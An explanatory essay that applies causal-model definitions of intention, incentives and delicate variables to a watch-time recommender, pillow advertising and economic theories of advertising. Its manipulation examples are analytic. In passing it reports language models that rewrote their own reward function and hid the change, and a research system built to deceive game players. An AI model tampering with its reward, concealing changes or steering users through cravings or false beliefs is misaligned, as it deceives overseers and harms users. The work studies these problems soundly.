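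Testing one variable at a time can miss what an agent intends. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and he would gain 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the reverse is also true. Testing each death separately would therefore suggest that he intends neither. So the definition allows us to fix a set of variables together, provided that no smaller set would remove the reason to act. Fixing both deaths removes Louis's reason and fixing only one does not, so he intends both. This condition also excludes side effects. If Louis cares only about killing Rufus, fixing Rufus's death is enough to remove his reason, so Sibella's death is not in the set.

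The modeller also has to choose which alternatives an action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these the "reference set" and show that the choice can change the verdict. A man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, a job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job at all. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, while working subtracts 1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7 in total.

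If the only alternative is not working, fixing the money gives him 5, fixing his girlfriend's admiration gives him 3, and fixing both gives him 8. He intends both because only the two together reach 7. If the only alternative is the second job, fixing her admiration is enough, because the second job would then be worth 9. In that case he intends only to impress her, and the money counts as something he would have had anyway. The paper suggests using a default action, such as doing nothing, as the alternative, sometimes together with what society regards as the moral choice. It concedes that people may disagree about the right model.

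### From variables to outcomes

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value that the variable ends up taking. Suppose a surgical robot operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The robot intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, nobody would say that the robot intended the death. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) therefore define intention for outcomes, which are particular values of variables in particular settings. A setting assigns a value to every background variable.

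Suppose an agent follows policy π, and let π̂ be an alternative policy from the reference set. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable in a setting if we can find a set of variables Y that includes it, and a set of settings for each variable in Y, such that the setting in question is among those chosen for that variable and

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}].

The left-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right-hand side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy if the variables in Y took the values that π would have given them, but only in the settings that W records. The last condition, minimality, requires that no smaller set of variables, and no smaller set of settings for any of them, satisfies the inequality.

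Ward and colleagues prove that the path test for an instrumental control incentive also applies to intention. A missing path rules out intention, but the presence of a path shows only that intention is possible. The graph does not include policies, so the path test alone cannot distinguish a system that satisfies users from one that exploits their cravings. Any difference has to come from the full definition of intention.

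### The "manipulative" recommender

The paper's running example is a recommender that is rewarded for watch time. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the system can infer which one from past interactions. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content matches their preference or is addictive, and otherwise does not. The system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not.

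Two policies always earn 1. One shows each user the genre they prefer, and the other shows everybody addictive content. Ward and colleagues call the first "helpful" and the second "manipulative".

We can find out what the addictive policy intends by comparing it with always showing comedy, which earns 0.5 because users who prefer drama don't watch. If those users were guaranteed to watch, always showing comedy would earn 1, the same as the addictive policy. No smaller change would close the gap, so the addictive policy intends for those users to watch. Comparing it with always showing drama gives the same result for users who prefer comedy.

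The helpful policy gets the same verdict because it also earns 1, and the comparison with always showing comedy involves the same numbers. Watching is the only thing about the user that the system can affect in this diagram, so it is the only thing about the user that either policy can intend. But the definition excludes watch time that the system would have got under any policy, such as when a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running.

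So the word "manipulative" comes from the name of an action. If we renamed the third kind of content "universally loved", no number or intention would change.

The model does contain information that distinguishes the policies. Ward and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who is not tempted by addictive content and watches only what matches their taste. With this user, the helpful policy still earns 1, while the addictive policy earns 0. But the definition of intention fixes outcomes and does not change how the user responds, so this comparison does not affect the verdict.

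### Adding a node for craving

The redrawings that follow are not in the paper. They apply its definition to the same recommender with more detail about the user.

Suppose a modeller adds two nodes between the content and whether the user watches it. "Match" is 1 if the content suits the user's taste, and "craving" is 1 if the content is addictive. The user watches if either is 1. Every policy leads to the same viewing as in the original diagram, so viewing records can't be used to distinguish the two diagrams.

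Suppose again that the user prefers drama and the alternative policy is to always show comedy. Under the addictive policy, this user's craving is 1. The alternative has an expected utility of 0.5 when nothing is held fixed. If we hold craving at 1, the user watches the comedy and the alternative's expected utility rises to 1. Craving alone is therefore a minimal set, so the addictive policy intends it. The addictive policy does not intend the absence of a match, because fixing that never helps the alternative.

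Under the helpful policy, the same user has a match of 1 and a craving of 0. Holding match at 1 raises the alternative to 1, so the helpful policy intends the match. Holding craving at 0 changes nothing, because comedy produces no craving. The same holds for any other alternative, since a lack of craving never makes anyone watch. The two policies now have different intentions, and they differ in the way most people would care about.

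If the modeller merges the two nodes into a yes-or-no variable, "enjoyment", which is 1 if either of them was 1, the difference disappears. Both policies set enjoyment to 1 for everyone, and both intend it. If enjoyment instead has three values (none, from a match, from a craving), the difference remains. The addictive policy intends enjoyment from a craving and the helpful policy intends enjoyment from a match, because the definition applies to outcomes. A verdict that named only the variable would still be the same for both. The table gives the verdicts for a user who prefers drama.

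| What the diagram includes between content and watching | Alternative policy | Helpful policy intends | Addictive policy intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | always comedy | watching | watching |
| match and craving | always comedy | match, watching | craving, watching |
| enjoyment, yes or no | always comedy | enjoyment, watching | enjoyment, watching |
| enjoyment, three values | always comedy | enjoyment from a match, watching | enjoyment from a craving, watching |
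| match and craving | the other optimal policy | nothing | nothing |

The incentive definition gives different results because it counts only what every optimal policy relies on. The helpful policy is optimal without relying on craving, and the addictive policy is optimal without relying on a match, so when craving and match are separate nodes, neither has an incentive on it. Every optimal policy relies on yes-or-no enjoyment, so merging the nodes creates an incentive. A designer who checked the detailed diagram would find no incentive on craving, yet training could still produce the addictive policy, because it earns as much reward as the helpful one.

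### Choosing what to compare it with

The last row of the table keeps the detailed diagram but changes the reference sets, so that each optimal policy is compared only with the other. Both policies earn 1, so the alternative is already as good without fixing any variables. The empty set satisfies the inequality, so every larger set fails the minimality condition. Neither policy therefore intends anything, not even that people watch, which is odd for a system trained for watch time.

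This can also happen with a larger reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test minimality against the best alternative in the set. If we apply their definition to policies, adding one equally good policy to the set removes every intention.

Ward and colleagues do not say explicitly in their definition whether minimality concerns one alternative or all of them, but in their proofs they take one alternative at a time. If minimality concerns one alternative, the addictive policy still intends craving as long as the set includes "always comedy". If it concerns all of them, their statement that the addictive policy intends people to watch is true only if the modeller leaves out the helpful policy.

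An exact tie between two policies is unlikely in practice. Suppose the system misreads the taste of one user in ten, so that the helpful policy earns 0.9. With the helpful policy as the only alternative, the addictive policy intends craving only in the users whose taste the system misreads. If craving were held at 1 for those users, the helpful policy would earn 1. Everyone else would have watched under the helpful policy too, so the addictive policy causes their craving but doesn't intend it.

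The helpful policy is arguably a better comparison than "always comedy", because it shows what addictive content gains over giving people what they like. But under this comparison, the system doesn't count as intending craving in nine users out of ten, even though they end up just as hooked as the tenth. The right comparison depends on what we think a decent recommender would have done, and the definition leaves that to the modeller.

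### Using the system's own model

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the same dependence in a version of the trolley problem, and concluded that intention "depends on the choice of variables". A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can divert it onto a loop where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it before it reaches the five. If the diagram has separate nodes for the hit and the man's death, and the hit stops the trolley, then the bystander intends the hit but not the death. If the diagram has one node for both, the bystander intends the death.

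A company could defend the addictive policy in the same way. It could add a node for "absorption", which addictive content produces and which keeps people watching. Craving would then be a by-product of absorption, with no arrow to watching, and the policy would intend absorption but not craving. That diagram might be correct for a single evening. Over a month, craving probably brings people back to the app, so the diagram needs an arrow from craving to watching.

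A natural reply is that the variables should be the ones the agent itself uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the single node is appropriate if the bystander cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Ward and colleagues normally judge intention by the agent's own picture of the world. In an old philosophical example that both papers discuss, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis thinks the uncle and the pedestrian are two people, so he does not intend the pedestrian's death, although a diagram drawn by someone who knew the facts would have one node for both.

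If this reply works, the redrawings above are not equally good, because one of them matches how the recommender represents its users. Whether the recommender intends craving then becomes a question of fact about it. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) similarly argues that an observer can understand an agent's intention only by referring to the same causal model as the agent. Someone who takes up sport may lose weight, get fit, live longer and win medals. All these effects follow from the same activity, so knowing them does not reveal which was the goal. Compagno also notes that blocking an effect in the middle of a chain blocks the effects after it, which would make it hard to show by experiment that a recommender intended craving as well as watching.

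The reply is reasonable for people, whose concepts we largely share. But Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may not use our concepts to represent a person. Its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even if it has that effect. Translating its concepts into ours could be computationally infeasible or even impossible.

There is some evidence that translation is possible in simple cases. Carroll and colleagues cite a system trained to play capture-the-flag whose internal activity tracked the status of the flag, and language models that represented the positions on a game board after training only on records of the game. Researchers knew what to look for in these cases because flags and board positions are parts of the game with agreed definitions, but nobody has a comparable list of the parts of a viewer's mind.

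Ward and colleagues accept that the causal models of real systems are difficult to examine, and offer a test based on how behaviour changes when someone fixes an outcome. The test assumes that the observer and the system share a representation of the environment, so we can't use it to choose the variables.

The reply also has the awkward consequence that a system with a cruder model of people can have fewer objectionable intentions. To maximise watch time, a recommender needs little more than an estimate of how likely this user is to watch this video. It doesn't need to distinguish a match from a craving, because both count equally towards its reward. If its internal model contains only that estimate, the correct diagram is the one with yes-or-no enjoyment, and the addictive policy intends nothing that the helpful policy does not. A more sophisticated system that represented craving separately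 would intend to produce it, while doing the same thing to users.

Ignorance is a fair excuse for Louis because the question is what to think of him. A person deciding whether to let their children use a recommender cares less about what it understands. One solution is to require less than a full intention to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a human manipulator need not be aware of intending to manipulate, and need only intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. The crude recommender might fit that description, since it intends people to watch and its policy takes no account of how it gets them to. But to call this reckless, an observer has to say which ways of keeping people watching it should have avoided, and so has to put craving back into the diagram.

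### Looking at the design instead

Developers know what they built, so their choices might determine which variables matter. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, take roughly this approach to deception. They propose four risk levels for research on deceptive systems, modelled on biosafety levels, and they need a threshold for what counts as deceptive. They adopt the definition in Ward et al. (2023), which says that a system deceives someone about a proposition if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person believes the proposition although it is false, and the system does not believe it. "Believes" is defined here by behaviour, specifically whether the system acts differently when the proposition is true than when it is false.

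It can be hard to tell whether a person is deceiving or persuading, because the speaker may be unsure or wilfully ignorant. Starace and colleagues argue that such borderline cases disappear with algorithms because "the developer defines what the algorithm operates on". If developers build a system to promote a proposition without encoding it as true, they have made a deliberate design choice and are responsible for it.

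This works well for one of their own systems, a deceptive character in a text-based role-playing game. One component infers a profile of the player from their actions and dialogue. A second inverts the profile so that it misstates what the player wants, and a third writes helpful-sounding replies that steer the player towards the false goal. The design includes the player's motivation as an explicit variable and has a component that falsifies it, so nobody has to guess how the system categorises the player. However, the designers' categories did not all suit the system equally well, as the profiling component identified players' motivations with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy but their belief systems with only 49 per cent.

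The watch-time recommender is a harder case because its developers specified three kinds of content and a reward for watching, and nothing in that design refers to craving. If the design determines which variables the diagram includes, we are back at the first diagram, in which both policies intend only that people watch. A developer could then avoid a finding of manipulation by leaving the relevant part of the user, such as craving, out of the design, although Starace and colleagues would still expect developers to understand their systems and answer for what those systems do.

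Starace and colleagues also apply the definition to behaviour that nobody designed. One of their case studies is an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), in which language models trained on simple ways of gaming their objective, such as flattering the user, sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function and hide the change. The developers set up the training stages but did not train the models to take this last step, so the design does not show which concepts the models used to do it. Starace and colleagues also recommend changing a system's inputs to see whether its behaviour changes, a test that does not depend on the design. But the tester must first decide which changes to try, and a tester who has never thought of craving as separate from enjoyment will not try changing one without the other.

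## An advertisement that changes a belief or a preference

People ordinarily distinguish what someone believes from what they want, so a modeller who gives each its own node is using a familiar distinction. But a purchase depends on both, and an advertisement can raise sales by changing either.

In an example with invented numbers, a pillow cures some people's stiff necks and does nothing for others. A user buys it if their estimate of the chance it will work, multiplied by the value they put on a cure, exceeds its cost of 3. Before seeing an advertisement, the user puts the chance at 0.2 and the value at 10, so the pillow is worth 2 to them and they do not buy it. After the advertisement, it is worth 4 to them and they buy it.

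Two explanations fit equally well. On the belief reading, the advertisement convinced the user that the pillow works more often, so the user's estimated chance of a cure rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and the value of a cure stayed at 10. On the preference reading, the estimated chance stayed at 0.2, but the advertisement made the user care twice as much about having a painless neck, so the value of a cure rose from 10 to 20.

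An advertising system that earns 1 for each purchase will show the advertisement in both cases. On the belief reading, a user who saw the advertisement but kept their old belief would value the pillow at only 2 and not buy it, so the reward would fall from 1 to 0. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on belief, but none on preference, which the advertisement did not change. On the preference reading, the incentive is on preference instead of belief. Suppose the designer has marked preference but not belief as delicate, meaning that the system should not use it as a means. The system then breaks that rule only on the preference reading, even though the advertisement and the purchase are the same on both.

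An advertisement can also change both the belief and the value, since any pair that multiplies to 4 leads to the same purchase. If it raised the belief to 0.32 and the value to 12.5, the user would care a quarter more about a cure. But they would still have bought the pillow at the old value (0.32 × 10 = 3.2), so the system has no incentive on preference even though it changed the user's preference. A stronger advertisement can pass both tests. If it raised the belief to 0.4 and the value to 20, the pillow would be worth 8, and returning either variable to its old level would still leave it worth 4. An incentive would appear only if the test returned both variables at once.

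### True and false advertisements

Neither diagram includes the actual chance that the pillow works. If that chance is 0.4, the advertisement has corrected a mistake. If it is 0.2, the user was already right and the advertisement has deceived them. The belief rises by the same amount in both cases, so a rule that protects only preference allows both, and a seller could lie about a worthless pillow without breaking the rule.

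Protecting beliefs as well as preferences would make an advertisement that lies count as manipulation, but also one that corrects a false belief. Carroll and colleagues point out that many changes in people are beneficial, such as when a news recommender keeps its users informed by updating their beliefs.

Under the current definition, a designer cannot instead protect the accuracy of the belief by adding a node for the error in the user's estimate. The system has an incentive on that error whether the advertisement increases or reduces it. If the true chance is 0.2, the advertisement raises the error from 0 to 0.2, and the user would not buy without that error. If the true chance is 0.4, the advertisement lowers the error from 0.2 to 0, and the user would not buy with the old error. The condition on direction that Evans and Kasirzadeh proposed would distinguish the two cases, because the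 system gains from a larger error in the first and a smaller error in the second.

The modeller would then need to know the truth, which is feasible for a pillow that someone has tested but much harder for a political claim. They would also have to decide which beliefs to check. Carroll and colleagues note that true statements can manipulate. For example, someone who does not want you to board a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. You would have accurate beliefs about those crashes but might still misjudge the danger.

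### Preferences over products and over outcomes

A designer who wants to protect only preference still has to decide what the preference is for. One option is the user's ranking of products. Before the advertisement, the user would rather have 3 in cash than the pillow, and afterwards they would rather have the pillow. That ranking changes on both the belief reading and the preference reading, so a rule that protects it would count the system as manipulative either way. The rule would also count nearly all useful information about products as manipulation, since information that never changes anyone's ranking does little to help people choose.

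The other option is the user's ranking of final outcomes, such as a painless neck or money in the bank. Learning that the pillow works more often need not change how much a painless neck matters to the user, so under the belief reading the system again does not count as manipulative. A node labelled "preference" could stand for either ranking. In Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game, the variable to protect was the player's ranking of the items for sale, and a player who learns that swords are useful will rank them higher. This may be partly why the player's knowledge and ranking were so hard to separate in that example.

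Rankings of outcomes seem closer to what people mean by someone's values, but it isn't obvious what counts as an outcome. The user may want a painless neck for its own sake, or because it would help them sleep. Suppose they value good sleep at 40 and at first think that curing their neck pain has a 0.25 chance of bringing it. A cure is then worth 10 to them. If the advertisement persuades them that the chance is 0.5, a cure is worth 20. This is a change of preference if the diagram stops at the neck, but a change of belief if it continues to sleep, because the user still values good sleep at 40 and has only revised the chance that a cure would bring it.

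### Betting on the pillow

An experiment that varies the price would not separate the two readings, because the user would pay up to 4 on either one. It would not help if the user were a little erratic and sometimes bought on a bad day. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods in economics and machine learning for inferring what people want from what they do. In the standard model, how often someone picks each option reveals only the differences in value between the options. Here that difference is 4 minus the price on both readings.

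A side bet looks more promising. Suppose the user can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the pillow works. If they care only about expected winnings, they will pay up to 0.40 for it on the belief reading and up to 0.20 on the preference reading. A company could run a similar test by offering a full refund if the pillow fails. The user would then pay only if the pillow works, so they should accept any price up to the value of a cure, which is 10 on the belief reading and 20 on the preference reading.

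Both tests assume that money is worth the same to the user whether or not the pillow works. But people without neck pain may get more out of what money buys, such as a holiday. Suppose money is worth 2⅔ times as much to this user if the pillow works. If they think it has a 0.2 chance of working, a ticket priced at 0.40 gives them a 0.2 chance of gaining 0.60 and a 0.8 chance of losing 0.40. With the gain weighted by 2⅔, the expected gain and loss are both 0.32. This user therefore bets exactly like one who thinks the chance is 0.4 and values money equally in both cases.

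Economists call this long-standing problem state-dependent utility. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, illustrates it with a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within the year. She would enjoy money more if he recovered and they could spend it together, so her bets on his recovery do not reveal her 10 per cent estimate. The example adapts one from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory infers beliefs from bets. Savage conceded that the problem was serious and wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

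An earlier version of Tsakas's paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), shows that any other belief fits a person's choices equally well if the person's utility in each state is rescaled to compensate. The pillow is a simple case, since 0.4 × 10 equals 0.2 × 20. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in a theory where people also care about what would have happened had they chosen differently. If people compare options only within a state, any two pairs of probability and utility with the same product are indistinguishable.

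Which pair of beliefs and preferences a person has matters to anyone asking whether the system has an incentive to change what people want. It may hardly matter to an advertiser who only wants to forecast pillow sales. According to Tsakas, some theorists used to think it hardly mattered in general, because every pair that fits the person's choices also predicts the same choices.

### Assumptions that separate the readings

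Tsakas credits several economists, including Jacques Drèze, Peter Fishburn and Edi Karni with David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, with solutions that use data beyond ordinary choices. One kind is what people say they would prefer under hypothetical conditions. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) shows that if these preferences satisfy a consistency condition, they yield a probability for each state and a utility that varies between states. Researchers can also ask people directly what they believe, as studies of persuasive chatbots do, if they are willing to trust the answers.

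Tsakas proposes that bets can still be used if people bet on something in which they have no stake. Suppose the user hears that a reviewer has predicted that the pillow will cure them, and that there is a 50 per cent chance the reviewer is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. The user then bets on whether the reviewer is a charlatan, once supposing that the pillow works and once supposing that it fails. Money may still be worth more to the user with a cured neck, but the state of the neck is fixed within each supposition, so the odds the user accepts reveal their belief about the reviewer.

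These two answers determine what the user believes about the pillow. Suppose the user puts the chance that the reviewer is a charlatan at 1/4 if the pillow works and at 2/3 if it fails. The user must then believe that the pillow has a 0.2 chance of working if the reviewer is a charlatan and a 0.6 chance if the reviewer is an expert. A charlatan's prediction carries no information, so 0.2 is also what the user believed before hearing about the reviewer. Answers of 1/3 and 3/4 would have given 0.4 instead of 0.2. A researcher could measure the change in belief by comparing the answers of a group that had seen the advertisement with those of a group that had not.

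The method assumes that the user doesn't care whether the reviewer is honest, which no choice data can confirm. It also assumes that the user updates beliefs by the rules of probability, though Tsakas explains how additional data could correct for people who don't. Finally, it assumes that the user has a definite belief for the bets to uncover.

Other assumptions separate the two readings by fixing either the belief or the preference. Rawat and Rust describe a common one, rational expectations, under which people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. If the pillow works for one buyer in five, whether or not they saw the advertisement, the user must have believed throughout that it had a 0.2 chance of working, so the preference reading is correct. But this assumption rules out deception because nobody in the model can hold a false belief, so the effect of a lie about the pillow would appear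 in the results as a new desire for a painless neck.

An analyst who knows what people want can infer their beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The players can safely be assumed to want to win, so the researchers could infer what they believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. The closest case in advertising is probably a raffle with a cash prize. If an advertisement sells more tickets for the same prize, it has presumably changed people's beliefs about the odds, unless it has made playing more fun. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends observing people on tasks where the researcher already knows the reward, and cites earlier work that used such tasks to estimate people's beliefs about the effects of their actions. Applying this to the pillow requires assuming that people reason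 about pillows as they do about those tasks.

A researcher can also change the environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their rewards up to a constant. In the pillow example, the researcher might tell users that the pillow cures half of all buyers. If users accept that figure, they should pay up to 5 on the belief reading and up to 10 on the preference reading.

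Rawat and Rust note that certain counterfactual predictions hold even when choices only partly reveal people's preferences. For example, the user would buy the pillow at 3.50 whether the advertisement changed their belief or their preference. But the incentive verdict depends on whether the user would still have bought it with their old belief, and the two readings disagree about that. The answer is no on the belief reading and yes on the preference reading.

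When the data do not settle a question, an analyst can report every answer that fits them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI agents. An agent's behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world, so the paper examines which actions the agent might take given that uncertainty. For the pillow, an honest report based only on sales data would have to include both verdicts.

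### Buying on impulse

The user may also still put the chance at 0.2 and value a cure at 10, but buy the pillow because the advertisement was hypnotic and appeared at one in the morning. On this impulse reading, the advertisement changes neither belief nor preference, so a designer who protects both would judge that the system does not manipulate the user. Yet bypassing a person's judgement is close to the centre of what many people mean by manipulation.

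Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot exclude readings of this kind. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. Our user's behaviour is therefore consistent with hating pillows and being very bad at avoiding them.

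Armstrong and Mindermann find that a preference for simplicity does not rule out such explanations, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. For example, a person might want nothing and just happen to behave as they do, or might want only to do whatever they are doing. Reversing both what a person wants and how well they pursue it also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so a person who wants money and pursues it well is about as simple to describe as one who wants to be poor and consistently fails. They also argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe a person's biases in detail.

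They illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his is stronger, and she decides to call. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he will win. She makes the same call in both cases, though her desires and her beliefs about who has the better hand are opposite. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell which explanation is right, but only if they already knew what its variables stood for.

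Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions cannot be derived from observation alone. People make them about each other all the time and often agree, so it seems obvious that a pillow advertisement is about stiff necks. A modeller who labels one node "belief" and another "preference" relies on the same assumptions.

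In an appendix, they use this framework to separate informative advertisements from manipulative ones. They define a system as overriding a person's reward function if it leads the person to act in a way that scores badly on that function compared with what the system could have brought about. The table applies this definition to the pillow, using the user's original value of 10 for a cure.

| Reading | True chance | Belief after | Value after | Incentive on belief | Incentive on preference | User's expected gain at the old value |
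|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accurate belief | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 | yes | no | 1 |
| false belief | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 | yes | no | −1 |
| new preference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | no | yes | −1 |
| impulse | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | no | no | −1 |

Unlike the incentive columns, the last column separates the true advertisement from the false one and flags the impulse purchase. But the analyst can fill it in only after deciding what the user wants. If the analyst uses the new value of 20, the user with the new preference gains 1 instead of losing 1. Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge that their definition has no natural zero, so a system that fails to make a person fully rational counts as overriding them. For example, if the pillow has a 0.4 chance of working and the system says nothing about it, the user misses an expected gain of 1, and this silence counts as an override. Influence that bypasses reasoning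 can also be fairly benign. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic warnings about smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new and do not seem clearly manipulative.

### How economists modelled the same purchase

Economists have disagreed for decades about which of these readings describes advertising, and their views on whether advertising benefits people depend partly on which one they accept. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) divides the field into persuasive, informative and complementary views.

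John Kenneth Galbraith held the persuasive view, writing that the main purpose of advertising was to create desires. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker replied that economists never need to assume that advertising does this. On their account, people ultimately want things like health or prestige, which they produce using products, time and knowledge. People's taste for these things stays fixed, and advertising makes them believe, correctly or incorrectly, that a product provides more of what they want.

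In a simple version of their model, a household that buys x units of a product gets Z = g(A)x units of what it wants, where g rises with the amount of advertising A. If each unit of the product costs p, each unit of Z costs p/g(A). For the pillow, Z is comfort. The pillow costs 3, and the user expects 2 units of comfort from it before the advertisement and 4 afterwards, so the price of a unit of comfort falls from 1.50 to 0.75. If they are willing to pay up to 1 per unit both before and after, they buy the pillow only after seeing the advertisement, even though their taste for comfort has not changed.

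A designer who adopted this model and protected only tastes would count no advertisement as manipulation, not even a false one. Stigler and Becker also doubted that anyone could tell persuasive advertisements from informative ones by their content. For example, an honest offer to sell a dollar bill for ten cents is purely informative but also very persuasive.

Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, let advertising change tastes, which raises the question of whether to judge the result by the old tastes or the new ones. They found that the market produces too much advertising even when judged by the new tastes, with the extra profits counted as a benefit. In an invented example, a monopolist makes a product for 2 a unit and sells 100 units at 5. A campaign that costs 150 changes people's tastes, so the firm can sell 120 units at 6, and its profit rises from 300 to 330. But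 100 of its revenue comes from charging existing customers 1 more per unit, which only moves money from them to the firm. Society gains only from the 20 additional units, which are worth about 6 each by the new tastes and cost 2 each to make. That gain is 80, so after the 150 spent on the campaign, society loses 70. Existing customers may like the product more, but this does not count as a gain because the comparison uses the new tastes for both situations.

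Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that this reasoning fails when there is more than one consumer. It assumes that, before the campaign, the product already went to the people who would value it most by the new tastes. Suppose instead that the campaign makes 30 of the original buyers lose interest, and they are replaced by 30 people who each value the product at 5 more than they do. This adds 150 and turns the loss of 70 into a gain of 80. So even economists who agreed that advertising changes tastes and should be judged by the new ones could disagree about whether it increases welfare.

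*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) also holds tastes fixed, but it treats an advertisement as a complement to the product, as butter is to bread, rather than as something that changes beliefs. Murphy explains in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* that people in effect buy the advertisement along with the product. In a diagram based on this theory, the user's preferences cover combinations of pillows and advertisements, and showing the advertisement changes which combination is on offer. The system would have no incentive to change the user's beliefs or preferences. The market could produce too much or too little advertising, depending on several of its features.

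The economist John Quiggin points out in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* (2006) that an advertisement can complement a product either by making it more enjoyable or by making people dissatisfied with what they already own. An advertisement of the first kind might make someone wearing a pair of shoes feel like a basketball star. Suppose an old phone is worth 10 to its owner, and a new one is worth 12 and costs 3. The owner keeps the old phone. If an advertisement raises the value of the new phone to 14, the owner buys it and ends up with 11 after paying. If an advertisement instead lowers the value of the old phone to 8, the owner also buys the new one, but ends up with 9. Both advertisements increase the difference in value between the phones from 2 to 4, so sales figures would look the same.

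Quiggin says that Becker and Murphy's model offers a way to tell these cases apart. People will pay to see an advertisement that is a good for them, while a seller has to pay or force them to watch one that is a bad. He thinks most advertising is a bad by that standard. *An Empirical Analysis of Complementarities Between the Consumption of Goods and Advertisements* notes that viewers often choose whether to watch, by changing channels or clicking away from an online video advertisement, and these choices provide some of the evidence that sales figures lack. But the phone owner would pay to avoid the second advertisement only if they knew beforehand that it would make them dislike their phone.

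## A recommender whose designers protect preferences but not loyalty

After choosing the variables that describe the user, a designer must still decide which of them the system must not use as a means. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) formalize this choice by having the designer mark some variables as "delicate" and change the training objective to remove the system's incentive to control them. The path test finds the same incentives in a given diagram whichever variables are marked, but the marking determines which of those incentives count against the system and, if the designer trains with the new objective, what the system learns to do.

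### What makes a variable delicate

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be both. Few designers would want to write down which beliefs a recommender should reward, and a system that tried to change them could do a lot of damage.

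The paper gives five reasons why a variable might be subtle:

- There is no defensible ranking of its values, or it would be unethical to build one into a system.
- A ranking exists, but the designers can't be trusted to describe it properly.
- The designers can't enforce the reward. If the variable is the physical implementation of the reward function, a system that tampers with it may also remove the penalty for tampering.
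- The law forbids the reward, as it might if a trading system were paid to move the market price of an asset.
- The designers want to keep roles separate, much as a judge may have to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

Removing the incentive to control a delicate variable is safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but survives rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are subject to many competing influences. One example of ordinary behaviour with a bad result is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove that one is stable.

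### Counting only some of an action's effects

Ordinary training scores an action by all of its effects on utility. Farquhar and colleagues replace this with a path-specific objective, which leaves out the effects that pass through the delicate variables. If Z stands for those variables and ā for a default action, the score of action a is

U_{a, Z_ā},

the utility that results when the system does a but Z takes the values it would have had under ā. This is the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive, used here to train a system instead of to examine one. If the system acts many times, the calculation also has to assume a policy for its later actions.

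On the diagram, the change amounts to deleting the arrows that carry the action's influence into the delicate variables. No path then runs from the action through Z to utility, so the path test rules out an incentive on Z. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this edited diagram is the right one to test because the trained system is optimal for the world it describes. But they warn that the system may still affect Z systematically as a side effect, since the arrows remain in the real world.

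The score is also hard to measure. Suppose a recommendation leads a person to visit the site tomorrow, and that visit affects later clicks both directly and by changing the person's preferences. To calculate the path-specific score, the designer needs to combine the direct effect of the visit with the preferences the person would have had without it. No experiment can put one person in both situations. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments alone cannot identify the score, except for effects one step ahead. A designer can compute it in a simulation, or estimate it by making further assumptions.

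### A person on the path

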